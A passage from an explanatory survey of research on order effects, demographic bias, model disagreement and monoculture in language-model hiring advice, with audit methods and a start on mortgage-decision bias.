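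The effect of order may be smaller in newer models. Vohra and Ravikiran had newer models rank four applicants of differing quality, with ties allowed, and the applicant listed first gained 0.11 places on average. That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or gender on the same rankings. The estimates are too imprecise to establish that order matters more than race or gender. The smaller order effect also isn't good evidence that models have improved, because these applicants differed more than Rozado's did and no model had to choose between equals.

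### Comparing two people or rating each alone

The form of the question can also matter. In Rozado's hiring study, models comparing two candidates side by side chose the one with the woman's name 56.9% of the time. Every model showed this preference, as did the combined results for every occupation, though it wasn't statistically significant for carpenters. The preference was stronger in occupations that employ more women. Adding a line stating each candidate's gender raised the figure to 58.9%.

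He then had the models rate the same CVs one at a time, from 1 to 10. CVs with women's names still scored higher on average, but the gap was only 0.09 standard deviations, and it wasn't statistically clear for any single model.

Part of the explanation may be that a slight preference rarely moves a whole-number rating from 7 to 8 but can settle a choice between two equally good CVs. Comparing the candidates side by side also seems to have strengthened the preference for women. If a model simply chose whichever CV it rated higher, a gap of 0.09 standard deviations would give women only about 53% of the choices, assuming normally distributed ratings.

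When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and gave each label equally often to men and women, the models chose both sexes at the same rate, so the preference came from the names, not the CVs.

It is less clear whether other preferences depend on the form of the question. In an earlier benchmark of requests for charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran designed their main test to see whether the same reversal would occur in hiring, and it didn't. The gap between Black and White applicants differed by 0.01 standard deviations between the two formats, with a margin of error of about ±0.16. A larger follow-up ruled out a ranking penalty for Black job applicants as big as the worst in the aid benchmark. Their data on credit and medical cases were too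 imprecise to rule out a penalty that large.

They found no clear difference between the formats for women either. Their models were newer than Rozado's and could declare a tie, and either difference could explain why they didn't reproduce his result. When four applications were identical except for the name, all five models ranked them equal every time. A recruiter who makes a model choose between evenly matched candidates may introduce a bias that allowing ties would avoid.

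### One more applicant, one more sentence

Suppose an employer must choose between two nurses, one with more experience and one with better qualifications. A third nurse then applies, with slightly worse qualifications than the second and no more experience. The third nurse shouldn't get the job, and her application gives the employer no reason to change its mind about the other two. But such a decoy often sways people towards the second nurse, because that nurse is now clearly better than one of the other candidates.

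Language models may also be swayed by irrelevant features. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, cite several studies in which features that should be irrelevant, including decoys, changed a model's judgment. One of these is Valkanova and Yordanov's 2024 paper, *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*.

An extra option can also change the result by shifting the positions of the others, even if it isn't a decoy. In the paint experiment by Yin and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini chose among plain colours at a temperature of zero. It almost always chose the second of two colours and always chose the middle one of three. Given beige and grey, in that order, it would almost always pick grey, but if white were added before them, it would pick beige. With CVs, the same model favoured the middle candidate at three of the four quality levels, so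 a late application could change which of two other candidates it preferred.

A model that scores each applicant in a separate request is immune to this, since it never sees the others.

Small additions to a file can affect the verdict even when the other candidates stay the same. Rozado found that candidates with pronouns after their names, "she/her" or "he/him", won 53% of comparisons against candidates without them. When he used the labels "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", the models chose A 52.3% of the time. But when four applications differed only in hobby or between comparable neighbourhoods, the models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested always ranked them equal.

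Whether a change of verdict is inconsistent depends on whether the added information ought to matter, which is sometimes hard to decide. Varshney and Ganuthula (2025), in *Signal or Noise?*, had versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude score CVs against a job description, with or without a description of the company. Adding the company clearly changed GPT's scores. Gemini's changed for a multinational but not clearly for a startup, and Claude's hardly changed. It isn't obvious which model behaved best. A startup may reasonably want different people from a multinational, so GPT may have used the information well and Claude may have ignored something relevant, but GPT may also have overreacted.

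### A certificate for a single recommendation

Vardi and Sedoc build this distinction into a test called a reliance certificate, which applies to one recommendation between two options. It estimates the recommendation's "warrant", the range of circumstances in which the recommendation has support. They call a narrower version of the original question a refinement, and a broader or related one an extension.

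The test has four tiers. For a choice between two nurses to manage a hospital ward, they might look like this:

| Tier | What changes | Example | Category if the advice changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Ask the same question ten more times | No warrant |
| 1 | Only the presentation | Swap the two nurses, or ask which is the worse choice | No warrant |
| 2 | The case becomes narrower | It is an intensive-care ward | Conditional warrant |
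| 3 | The case becomes broader or moves to a related one | The job is to manage an outpatient clinic | Basic warrant |

A recommendation that stays the same across all four tiers has strong warrant. Otherwise, the lowest tier with any change decides the category, regardless of the results in higher tiers. The employer can use the category to decide what to do next. If the advice changes when only the wording of the question changes, the employer has no good reason to rely on it. If it changes only for intensive care, the employer needs to find out what kind of ward it is.

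The rule is so strict that even a strong preference will often fail at tier 0. A model that picks the first nurse 95% of the time has only about a 60% chance of picking her in all ten repeats. Vardi and Sedoc record the number of changes in each tier, which an employer can use to tell a single changed answer from an even split.

In their version, one language model writes the alternative questions and another answers them. To check the questions, they had 18 people classify a sample of 24 into tiers. A majority agreed with the intended tier for 23 of them.

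The main validation used 100 either-or questions on 22 topics, none with an answer that is easy to look up. One asked whether hotels near an airport or in a resort area are usually nicer. The full procedure covered seven models. GPT-5.6 Sol had no warrant for 25 of its 100 answers, compared with 81 for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model.

There were no right answers to compare with, so Vardi and Sedoc used agreement among people. They reasoned that if one option is better under most readings of a question, people who read it differently should still tend to agree. Each question went to about 21 people. For all seven models, recommendations had stronger warrant on questions where people agreed more. The link was statistically clear for six of the models, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.59. Most of the information came from the repeats and the changes in presentation, and Tier 3 added little.

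A second test used 40 questions, some about hiring, in ten sets of four. Each set had one question for each category, and subject specialists had written or checked the questions in advance. With five of the six models tested, the certificate clearly tended to rise from one expected category to the next. It matched the expected category exactly for 60% of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol but only 30% with GPT-4.1-nano, compared with the 25% expected from random assignment.

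Asking a model how confident it is would take much less work, but the answer can be misleading. When asked whether a musician does better to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4-mini both reported 100% confidence in their answers. Both changed their answers when asked again and when the presentation changed.

A stable recommendation may still be wrong. Vardi and Sedoc point out that a "stubborn" model could earn strong warrant for everything it recommends. For example, a model that always prefers the graduate of the more famous university would give the same answer on every repeat, in either order, for any ward and any clinic. It would pass every tier but might be wrong about most of the nurses. The certificate can also miss problems because it covers only a limited number of variations.

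Agreement among people doesn't show whether a model's answer is right either. When asked whether an electric car or a train uses less energy per person, people split almost evenly, while both Claude models kept to one answer throughout. That split doesn't make the models wrong, and on other questions most people may share a mistake. An unstable answer isn't always a fault. If two nurses are almost equally good, a model that names each of them half the time informs the employer more accurately than one that always names the same nurse. The certificate is most useful for finding recommendations to distrust. There is still little evidence that it works for judgments about people, since most of the questions were about things like hotels and transport.

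### When the models agree with each other

A model can give the same verdict every time and still disagree with another model. In the interview experiment, GPT-5.4-pro always rated the answers about a conflict with a teammate and about receiving tough feedback "Leaning No Hire", while GPT-5.4-mini always rated both "Leaning Hire". Across all nine models, *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* reports an agreement of 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. An employer that switches to a different version of the same product may therefore reject people it would previously have interviewed.

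Inconsistent verdicts are a nuisance for an individual employer, but they have an advantage for applicants, because someone misjudged by one employer may do better with another. Suppose each of ten employers wrongly rejects 30% of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million. Now suppose they all adopt one model that wrongly rejects only 20%. Each employer rejects fewer good applicants than before, but if the model judges an applicant the same way each time, one good applicant in five gets no interview from any of the ten.

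Economists and computer scientists call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a field of identical plants that a single disease can destroy. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed theoretically how a widely used hiring algorithm could leave the labour market as a whole worse off. Employers can lose as well as applicants. If two firms rank candidates with the same model and the first hires the top candidate, the second has to take the next name on the same list, with the same mistakes, when its own recruiters might have spotted someone the model missed.

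Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, measured how far models agree about whom to reject. They tested ten open-weight models from ten developers, both before post-training (the base model) and after it. They used data on real vacancies and careers to generate 760 hiring decisions in 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. For each decision, they gave the model a vacancy and two short profiles and asked it whom to interview. They presented one of the profiles in eight versions, varying the name to suggest race and gender, and the graduation year to suggest an age of either 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. Every model judged each version 20 times, with that profile listed first in half the runs so that order effects cancelled out.

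A profile counted as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose it less than half the time. This happened to 5.6% of profiles with the base models and 17.3% after post-training. The figure would have been about 1% if every model had decided by tossing a coin, and about 50% if all ten had agreed completely. The base models agreed somewhat more than they would have by chance, and post-training increased their agreement considerably.

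Much of this may be an improvement. Bone and colleagues measured how well each profile's job title, degree and skills matched the vacancy. Differences in this match explained 9% of the variation in the base models' choices and 17% after post-training. When one profile is weaker, models that judge well should all reject it. But the measure compares the meanings of words, so it is a rough guide to who was better qualified.

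Applicants near the cut-off lose most from such agreement. A very strong applicant gets interviews whether the models agree or not, and a very weak one gets few in either case. Someone slightly below the usual cut-off benefits when employers weigh qualifications differently, because one may value her unusual degree or overlook a gap in her skills. If they all weigh qualifications the same way, she falls slightly short everywhere. Employers also compete for the same top applicants, who can take only one job each.

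Bone and colleagues found that post-training increased the models' penalty for older profiles. The base models chose the older version of a profile about 2 percentage points less often than the younger one, and post-training added 3.6 points to that gap. The gap grew in eight of the ten models, and in IBM's Granite 4 it went from zero to 10 points. After post-training, the models excluded on average 20.1% of the older profiles and 14.5% of the younger ones.

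Exclusion rose overall mostly because the models agreed more about applicants in general; their shared biases rose much less. But only bias can explain the differences between the groups, because the eight versions of a profile had the same qualifications. Across the eight groups, the exclusion rate ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% with the base models and from 12.2% to 21.7% after post-training. The gap between the highest and lowest rates therefore grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio between them fell from about 2.9 to 1.8.

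For one model, Olmo 3, the developer had released versions from several stages of post-training. The age penalty roughly doubled, from 5 to 10 points, at the stage where the model learns from examples of good replies. The model's ability to match applicants to vacancies also improved most at that stage, so a developer who removed the stage to reduce the bias would lose that improvement too.

The 17.3% figure comes from giving all ten models the same profile next to the same single rival, so it doesn't estimate how many people can't find work. Someone who applies to ten employers meets ten different sets of competitors, the employers may use different instructions, and many won't use a language model at all. The exclusion rate also depends heavily on the design. When Bone and colleagues had the models rate each profile alone from 1 to 10, the rate after post-training was between 47% and 55%,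 depending on the group, compared with less than 1% for the base models. In both designs, post-training raised exclusion and older applicants fared worse. An employer that tests only its own model can't detect this exclusion because it doesn't know whom the others rejected.

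## How race, gender and age change hiring advice

Most research on race and gender in hiring advice uses the paired audit, the method that let Bone and colleagues separate bias from differences in qualifications.

### How a paired audit works

Gao and colleagues adapted the field experiments on human employers by putting language models in the employer's place. For each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, they invented four candidates with schools, grades and past employers that suited the area and the industry. Each candidate applied twice, once under a distinctively White name and once under a distinctively Black one. This gave 24,024 pairs of applications for each model. The models saw one application at a time, so they never compared the two names.

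In most pairs both applications got the same answer. Those pairs add equally to the totals for both groups and cancel out. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate got a "yes", *c* the number in which only the Black-named candidate did, and *n* the number of all pairs. The callback gap is then

$$\Delta = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{White}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{Black}) = \frac{b - c}{n}$$

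For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443. The difference of 510, divided by 24,024, gives a gap of 2.12 percentage points, about the same as Kline and colleagues found among large American employers.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could have produced such a difference. If the names made no difference, each split pair would be like a coin toss, and *b* and *c* should come out roughly equal. The test statistic is

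$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c}$$

where subtracting 1 corrects for the fact that the counts are whole numbers. Chance alone pushes this above 3.84 only 5% of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo it is 509² divided by 1,396, or about 186.

The test needs many pairs because only pairs whose two versions get different advice provide evidence about a gap. If 5% of pairs do, an auditor needs roughly 3,900 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of one percentage point. An employer that tests a new screening tool on 200 CVs with swapped names will miss most gaps of the size found in this research.

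Names can affect individual answers even when the gap between groups is zero. GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, answered yes only for the White-named candidate in 1,382 pairs and only for the Black-named one in 1,421. The gap is only 0.16 percentage points, but the answers differed in nearly 12% of all pairs, twice the share for GPT-3.5-turbo. Whatever the cause, the balance between groups doesn't help the applicants who were rejected in those pairs. Some of the differences may be random variation, which can occur even at a temperature of zero. Others may be reactions to particular names that balance out across the two groups. An auditor could distinguish between these causes by submitting the same file under the same name twice.

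### A gap that changed direction

The table shows half of the 14 models that Gao and colleagues tested. A positive gap favours White-named or male candidates, and a negative one favours Black-named or female candidates. An asterisk marks a gap too small to distinguish from zero.

| Model | Released | "Yes" rate in the race test (%) | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
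| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25 | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78 | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured White-named candidates. Of the 13 models released from 2024 on, seven clearly favoured Black-named candidates and four showed no detectable gap. The other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, slightly favoured Black-named candidates, but the gaps were too small to remain statistically significant after correcting for testing many models. Gao and colleagues had gender results for 13 models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, ten models favoured women and two showed no gap.

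These gaps are hard to compare because some models approved nearly everyone and others very few. For example, if a model's underlying scores are normally distributed and one group averages 0.1 standard deviations higher than the other, the gap is 4 points and the impact ratio is 0.93 when half of the lower-scoring group passes. When only 10% of that group passes, the gap shrinks to 1.9 points, but the impact ratio falls to 0.84. When 90% passes, the gap is 1.6 points and the ratio is 0.98. GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91% of candidates, so a gap of 2 points may reflect a larger difference in scores than the same gap in a model that passes half. Claude 3 Haiku passed only about a quarter of candidates, and its gap of 5.8 points gives men an impact ratio of roughly 0.79.

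Gao and colleagues describe the pattern as a shift across model generations, from favouring White names to favouring Black names and then towards neutrality. The evidence for the first shift depends on a single model from 2023. The move towards neutrality fits OpenAI's models, but GLM-5.1, the newest model in the test, had the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. They also note that models favouring Black-named candidates tend to favour women. That correlation is about 0.3 across the 13 models with both results, and it disappears when GPT-3.5-turbo is excluded.

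### One model, several answers

VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored women about 0.45 points higher than men on a 100-point scale, whereas Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured men. An, Huang and colleagues generated about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned experience, education, skills and names, and had five models score them. They didn't need matched pairs, because with random assignment and so many CVs the groups have the same qualifications on average.

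The scores also show why an audit has to look at race and gender together. Compared with White men, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave Black women 0.38 points more, White women 0.22 more and Black men 0.30 less. In a pool with equal numbers of men and women, Black candidates would average only 0.07 points less than White candidates. An auditor who compared the races without separating the sexes could easily conclude that race hardly mattered, even though Black men scored lowest of the four groups and Black women highest.

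All five models favoured women, and most scored Black men lower than White men. The differences are tiny on a 100-point scale, but they can affect who passes a cut-off. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants, GPT-3.5 Turbo's scoring would raise a Black woman's chance of advancing by 1.7 percentage points and lower a Black man's by 1.4.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, obtained a third result with the same family of models. Through a public records request, they collected real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district and used the 801 that included both a CV and a recorded interview. They first compared the models' ratings of these applicants, but the results were inconclusive. GPT-3.5 gave Black and Hispanic applicants the top rating more often than White applicants,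 yet with a lower cut-off White applicants passed more often. The estimates were imprecise, and some groups may have had stronger applicants.

The researchers made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes, by changing the names, titles and pronouns throughout the CV and the interview transcript. Eight models, including GPT-3.5, rated each version from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones, though the racial differences varied more from model to model.

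Published results may disagree partly because the name *GPT-3.5* covers several versions. However, *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two earlier CV audits of the same version. One found extensive racial and gender bias, while the other found neither but did find bias over pregnancy and political affiliation. The age of the version tested can therefore explain at most part of the disagreement, and the design of the test has to account for the rest.

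### What else a name carries

The best-known evidence that language models favor White names comes from embedding models, which measure how similar a CV is to a job description rather than write a verdict. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three of these models on more than 500 real CVs in nine occupations. The researchers added a first name and the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans, to the top of each CV, then selected the 10% closest to each job description. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. White men's names did better than Black men's in every test that compared them.

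These percentages show how often a difference was statistically significant, not how large it was, so they can't be compared with a callback gap of two points.

The result also depended on which names were used. To imitate a real pool of American applicants, Wilson and Caliskan had used White names that appear about five and a half times as often in a large collection of text as the Black ones. When they repeated the test with equally common names, Black names did better in 51.9% of the tests and White names in 22.2%. The embedding models may have been reacting to how common a name was rather than the race it suggests. This may make little difference to applicants, because if Black applicants more often have rare names, a model that marks down rare names will still put them at a disadvantage. But the cause matters for fixing the problem, and an auditor who picks a different list of names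 can get the opposite result from the same model.

The rest of the CV also affects how often gender makes a difference. When Wilson and Caliskan cut each CV down to a name and a job title, the share of tests with a significant gender difference rose from 63% to 85%, perhaps because the name made up more of the text.

Researchers can state a candidate's race and gender outright instead of signalling them through names, as Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) did in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*. This removes any doubt about what the model was reacting to, but few real applicants write their race on a CV. Names seem to signal race and gender quite well to chat models. When Gaebler and colleagues asked their models to guess each applicant's race and gender, the answers mostly matched the intended group more than 90% of the time, excluding cases where a weaker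 model gave no usable answer.

### The company, the cut-off and the form of the answer

Many audits give the model little more than a CV and a job title. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found almost no bias in simple tests of this kind when the models were explicitly told not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks then kept those instructions but added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location, a description of its culture copied from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 points, and every bias that appeared favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

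It isn't clear which detail made the bias appear. If the model previously passed almost everyone, a stricter standard moves more candidates close to the cut-off, where an existing preference can start to change verdicts. The model might also treat a page about a company's values as a sign that the employer wants a more diverse workforce. Karvonen and Marks found that combinations of details could raise or lower the bias unpredictably, which suggests that no single explanation is enough.

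*Minimal But Conditional* (2026) found very little racial or gender bias in three newer models. As a positive control, the study first checked that the models gave better CVs better ratings, since a model that ignored the CVs could also appear unbiased. It then tried to provoke bias by weakening the candidates, making the prompt more casual and adding language about cultural fit. Racial and gender bias stayed very small throughout, though the one open-weight model reacted to a few explicit signs of minority status. This conflicts with what Karvonen and Marks found, perhaps because the models or the wording differed. Gaebler and colleagues also found a stable pattern when they reworded the request, left out the interviews or replaced the diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, but they ran these checks only on GPT-3.5.

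Results can also depend on whether the model rates candidates alone or side by side, as Rozado found for gender. Gao and colleagues used a separate yes-or-no answer for each candidate, which will hide a slight preference unless the candidate is near the cut-off.

They also switched off the GPT-5 models' reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it answers. This made the experiment cheaper and easier to repeat, but a recruiter using a current model may well have reasoning switched on. Working through the requirements first could make a model rely less on a name, or give it more opportunity to justify a preference. The nearest evidence is from an old model, GPT-3.5, which showed similar gaps whether or not Gaebler and colleagues had it summarise the applicant's qualifications before rating them, but this is weak evidence about models trained to reason at length.

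### Where the preference comes from

Gao and colleagues suspected that post-training was the cause, and Wang and colleagues tested this directly. They built candidate profiles from public labour-market data for 177 American occupations, stated each candidate's race, gender and any disability, and tested 29 models. Models that had been through post-training selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others. The advantage for women was about the same as that from an extra year of education.

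Wang and colleagues could compare a model before and after post-training in ten cases. After post-training, the advantage for women and for Black candidates was about five times as large, and the penalty for disabled candidates was about two and a half times as large.

The base models, however, hardly responded to anything in the profiles. Post-training also made the effects of education, experience and skills three to five times as large. Relative to those effects, the advantage for women grew by 10% to 50%, and the disability penalty shrank. Much of the change may therefore come from models learning to use the whole profile, including race and gender, and less from a new preference for particular groups.

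Bone and colleagues, who signalled race and gender through names, found much smaller changes. Post-training raised the selection rate for Black-named and female-named profiles by only 1.1 to 1.5 points on average, and a few unusual models accounted for most of that. The base versions of Gemma 3 and Granite 4 chose Black-named profiles about 7 points less often than White-named ones. Post-training mostly removed this penalty, bringing both gaps close to zero. Without those two models, the average change for race disappears.

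The two studies used different models and profiles, so the use of names in one and stated race in the other is only one possible reason they disagree. If it is the main reason, audits that state a candidate's race overstate the effect of race on ordinary applicants, whose race the model has to infer.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the source of the disability penalty in Olmo 3's published training data. Its safety portion had 34% fewer examples arguing for the equal standing of disabled people than similar examples about gender, and 40% fewer than similar examples about race. This gap is consistent with the penalty, but nobody has yet retrained the model on more balanced data to see whether the penalty goes away.

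The quality of the CVs also affects the outcome. After post-training, the models gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more credit than other candidates for the same general skills, but penalized all three groups more for lacking work experience. An audit that uses only complete, polished CVs may therefore find a larger advantage for these groups than real applicants with thin CVs would get.

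### Why age is harder to test

An auditor can change the name on a CV and leave the rest alone, but changing the age also changes either the applicant's experience or how that experience looks. A 55-year-old nurse has usually worked for about 30 years and a 27-year-old for about five. If the auditor gives each nurse a full work history typical for their age, the older one is better qualified. If the auditor gives both the same five years of work, the older one seems to have an unexplained gap of 25 years.

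Bone and colleagues changed only the graduation year and found that post-trained models penalised older profiles by 1.2 to 12.7 points. Because the rest of the profile stayed the same, older applicants had no more to show for their extra years than recent graduates, and some of the penalty could be a reaction to that. Such a reaction isn't quite a dislike of older people, though a human recruiter might react the same way and the applicant would still suffer.

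*Minimal But Conditional* found only one systematic preference, which was for candidates who seemed more experienced. Most of this apparent age effect came from the way the CVs had been put together, and the modest effect that remained appeared only when the prompt was casual. Evidence on age is thus weaker than evidence on race or gender, even though the measured gaps are often larger. Researchers could strengthen it by giving older candidates a full career and younger ones a shorter but equally relevant one, and having experienced recruiters confirm that the two are equally strong. However, this would bring back the human judgments that the paired audit was meant to avoid.

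### Stereotypes formed through repeated decisions

The bias described so far comes from training. A model that makes many hiring decisions and receives feedback on the outcomes can also develop new biases.

Suppose an employer recruits from two towns, and workers from both succeed 80% of the time. The employer hires one person from each. There is a 32% chance that one succeeds and the other fails. If that happens and the employer then always hires from the town with the better record, it will never go back to the other. The successful town's recorded success rate can fall but never reach zero, and the other town's stays at zero because nobody else from there is hired. The employer will firmly believe that workers from one town are better, with plenty of data that seems to support this, and will have no way to discover that it is false.

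Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, tested whether language models form new biases about groups as they make decisions, using a task that psychologists had developed for people. The models assigned members of invented groups to jobs. The groups didn't differ in ability, and the models couldn't have learned stereotypes about them in training. The models still came to sort the groups into different jobs. Their assignments were less fair than those of human participants, and newer and larger models did worse. Most of the remedies the researchers tried had limited effect, but explicitly rewarding the models for trying out people from groups they had less information about reliably reduced the sorting.

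*Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) reports that stereotypes also emerged in simulated workplaces run by several language models. The simulated workers had only numbers, to keep out biases from training, and at first the models associated all of them about equally with every job. When the workers had names and descriptions instead, the associations differed from the start. Andrew He, a 28-year-old man with glasses, scored 0.52 for data scientist, although his description included nothing about his qualifications.

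A chatbot that judges one CV and keeps no record of earlier ones can't form a stereotype in this way, but it can if an employer gives it a memory or puts the results of past hires into the prompt. Feedback on real hires is also slower and less clear than feedback in a game, which might weaken the effect or give the few early results more weight. A paired audit before the system goes into use would miss this bias because it hasn't formed yet, so the employer would have to repeat the audit later with the system's accumulated records included.

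### What a name swap can and cannot show

If a model's recommendations differ systematically between applications that are identical except for the name, the name caused the difference. The test can show this without any agreement about who deserves the job. The result may not hold for other models, prompts or kinds of CV.

A name-swap audit that finds no bias proves much less than one that does. Gaebler and colleagues imagine a screening tool that deletes names and pronouns before it rates anyone. The tool would pass the audit, but it could still mark people down for traits that correlate with their race or sex, such as their word choice or college. In the Texas applications, models could still infer race and gender after the researchers had removed the obvious signs.

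Karvonen and Marks removed the names from CVs and signalled race through membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mostly White one nearby, such as Georgetown. This was enough to produce racial bias in some models. Colleges can also differ in prestige and fields of study, so this comparison isolates race less well than a name swap.

A name swap also cannot detect a rule that treats both versions of a file alike but rejects more women than men, such as a requirement of unbroken employment. To detect such a rule, an auditor needs the selection rates of real applicants. But groups of real applicants may also differ in their qualifications, which is the difficulty Gaebler and colleagues faced at the start.

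### Fault, correction or artefact

Researchers disagree about how to interpret gaps that favour women and Black candidates. Gao and colleagues argue that they are a fault, because a screener that favours any group fails to treat people equally. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, a summary of Gaebler's study extended to 11 models, also warns against treating such a gap as a "fairness fix", since it may be an overcorrection from post-training.

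The advantage a model gives Black applicants doesn't make up for discrimination elsewhere for any particular person. Wang and colleagues calculate from past field experiments that human employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified White ones, so an advantage of 8% or 9% from a model looks small. But a Black applicant whom a biased manager turns away gets nothing from a model at another firm to which she never applied, and a White applicant may lose an interview at that firm without ever having benefited from the manager's bias. The size of the advantage also has nothing to do with the size of the harm, since it varies from model to model and nobody chose it. The models also penalize disabled applicants, who fare worst with human employers in the same comparison.

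A better argument for the gap is that the same CV can indicate different levels of ability. If a Black applicant had to overcome more obstacles to get the same degree, the degree may be evidence of greater ability, and a model that gave it more weight would be predicting well. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the models' inferences are accurate or harmful. Finding out would require data on how the people hired went on to perform, which a test with invented candidates can't provide. Even an accurate inference would judge individuals by their race, which equal treatment rules out.

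Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, suspect that the reversed gap is partly an artefact of the test. They asked eleven models and about 2,000 people in Germany and the United States to rate invented people, including job applicants, tenants and immigrants, from the same short descriptions. Social scientists use such descriptions because people are more candid when a study's purpose is hard to see, but the method seems to fail with models. For example, people in Germany felt more distant from Muslims and from people from mostly Muslim countries, but some models rated Syrians above Poles and Ukrainians. Post-trained models generally rated marginalised groups more favourably, yet negative biases towards those groups persisted in less explicit tests. Weeber and colleagues conclude that mentioning a group openly prompts the model to give the answer it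 learned to give about that group.

A 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and others found that language models showed little open prejudice when a text stated a person's race, but substantial bias when the person wrote in African American English. If hiring models behave the same way, an applicant's name could help them while the way their cover letter is written hurts them more. An audit that only swaps names would then detect only the benefit.

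But the gap isn't only an artefact, because real CVs carry names, and a model that favours some names in a test can be expected to favour them in use. When Karvonen and Marks added alumni networks, which signal race less directly than stating it, the bias still favoured Black candidates, although a model that knows Howard is a historically Black university may treat it as an open statement of race. A direct test would give the same models the same CVs and signal race first by name, then by college, then by dialect. If the advantage for Black candidates turned into a penalty as the signal became less obvious, Weeber and colleagues would be largely right, and much of the name-swap evidence would reflect how models react to a visible label more than how they treat applicants.

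## Bias in advice on credit, immigration, punishment, education and care

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues gave language models short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked about the speaker. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, they also convicted these speakers more often and, for murder, chose the death penalty more often. The defendant's own words were the only evidence, so the experiment shows what the models associate with the dialect but doesn't measure how much the dialect would affect their decisions if they had a full case file.

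Tamkin and colleagues covered many more kinds of decision in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). They used a language model to generate situations that might call for a yes-or-no decision about a person, and to write 70 questions with blanks for the person's details. Then they filled in different ages, races and genders and compared the probability of a "yes". Claude 2, an Anthropic model from that year, favoured some groups and disadvantaged others in some settings.

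This comparison works only if "yes" is always good for the person. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies two questions where it isn't, including whether to suspend someone's account permanently, and drops five questions in all for this and other faults. Human raters had checked only 29 of the 70 questions. Five bad questions probably don't change the overall result, but a single invented question on a topic is weak evidence about that field. Later researchers have tested individual fields in more depth, often with real files.

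### Credit

In an early test of mortgage advice, Bowen and others used 1,000 real loan records to build 6,000 applications that varied the applicant's stated race and credit score. GPT-4 Turbo's decisions showed racial disparities. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes that work and tests a less direct signal, the applicant's neighbourhood.

They took applications that real lenders had rejected in five American states in 2023, all from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. Each prompt gave the applicant's income, debts and loan details, along with the area's income relative to the wider city and its percentage of minority residents. A second version of each application replaced the two area figures with those of a mostly White area of similar income in the same city. Four small open-weight models judged the resulting 8,373 pairs. The comparisons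 in the table cover three minority groups in each of the five states.

| Model | Average extra denials in minority areas (points) | Comparisons with clearly more denials (of 15) | Comparisons with clearly more reasons for denial (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 15 | 14 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 13 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 11 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | 2 | 12 |

The gap was largest for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% when the same applications had a White area's figures.

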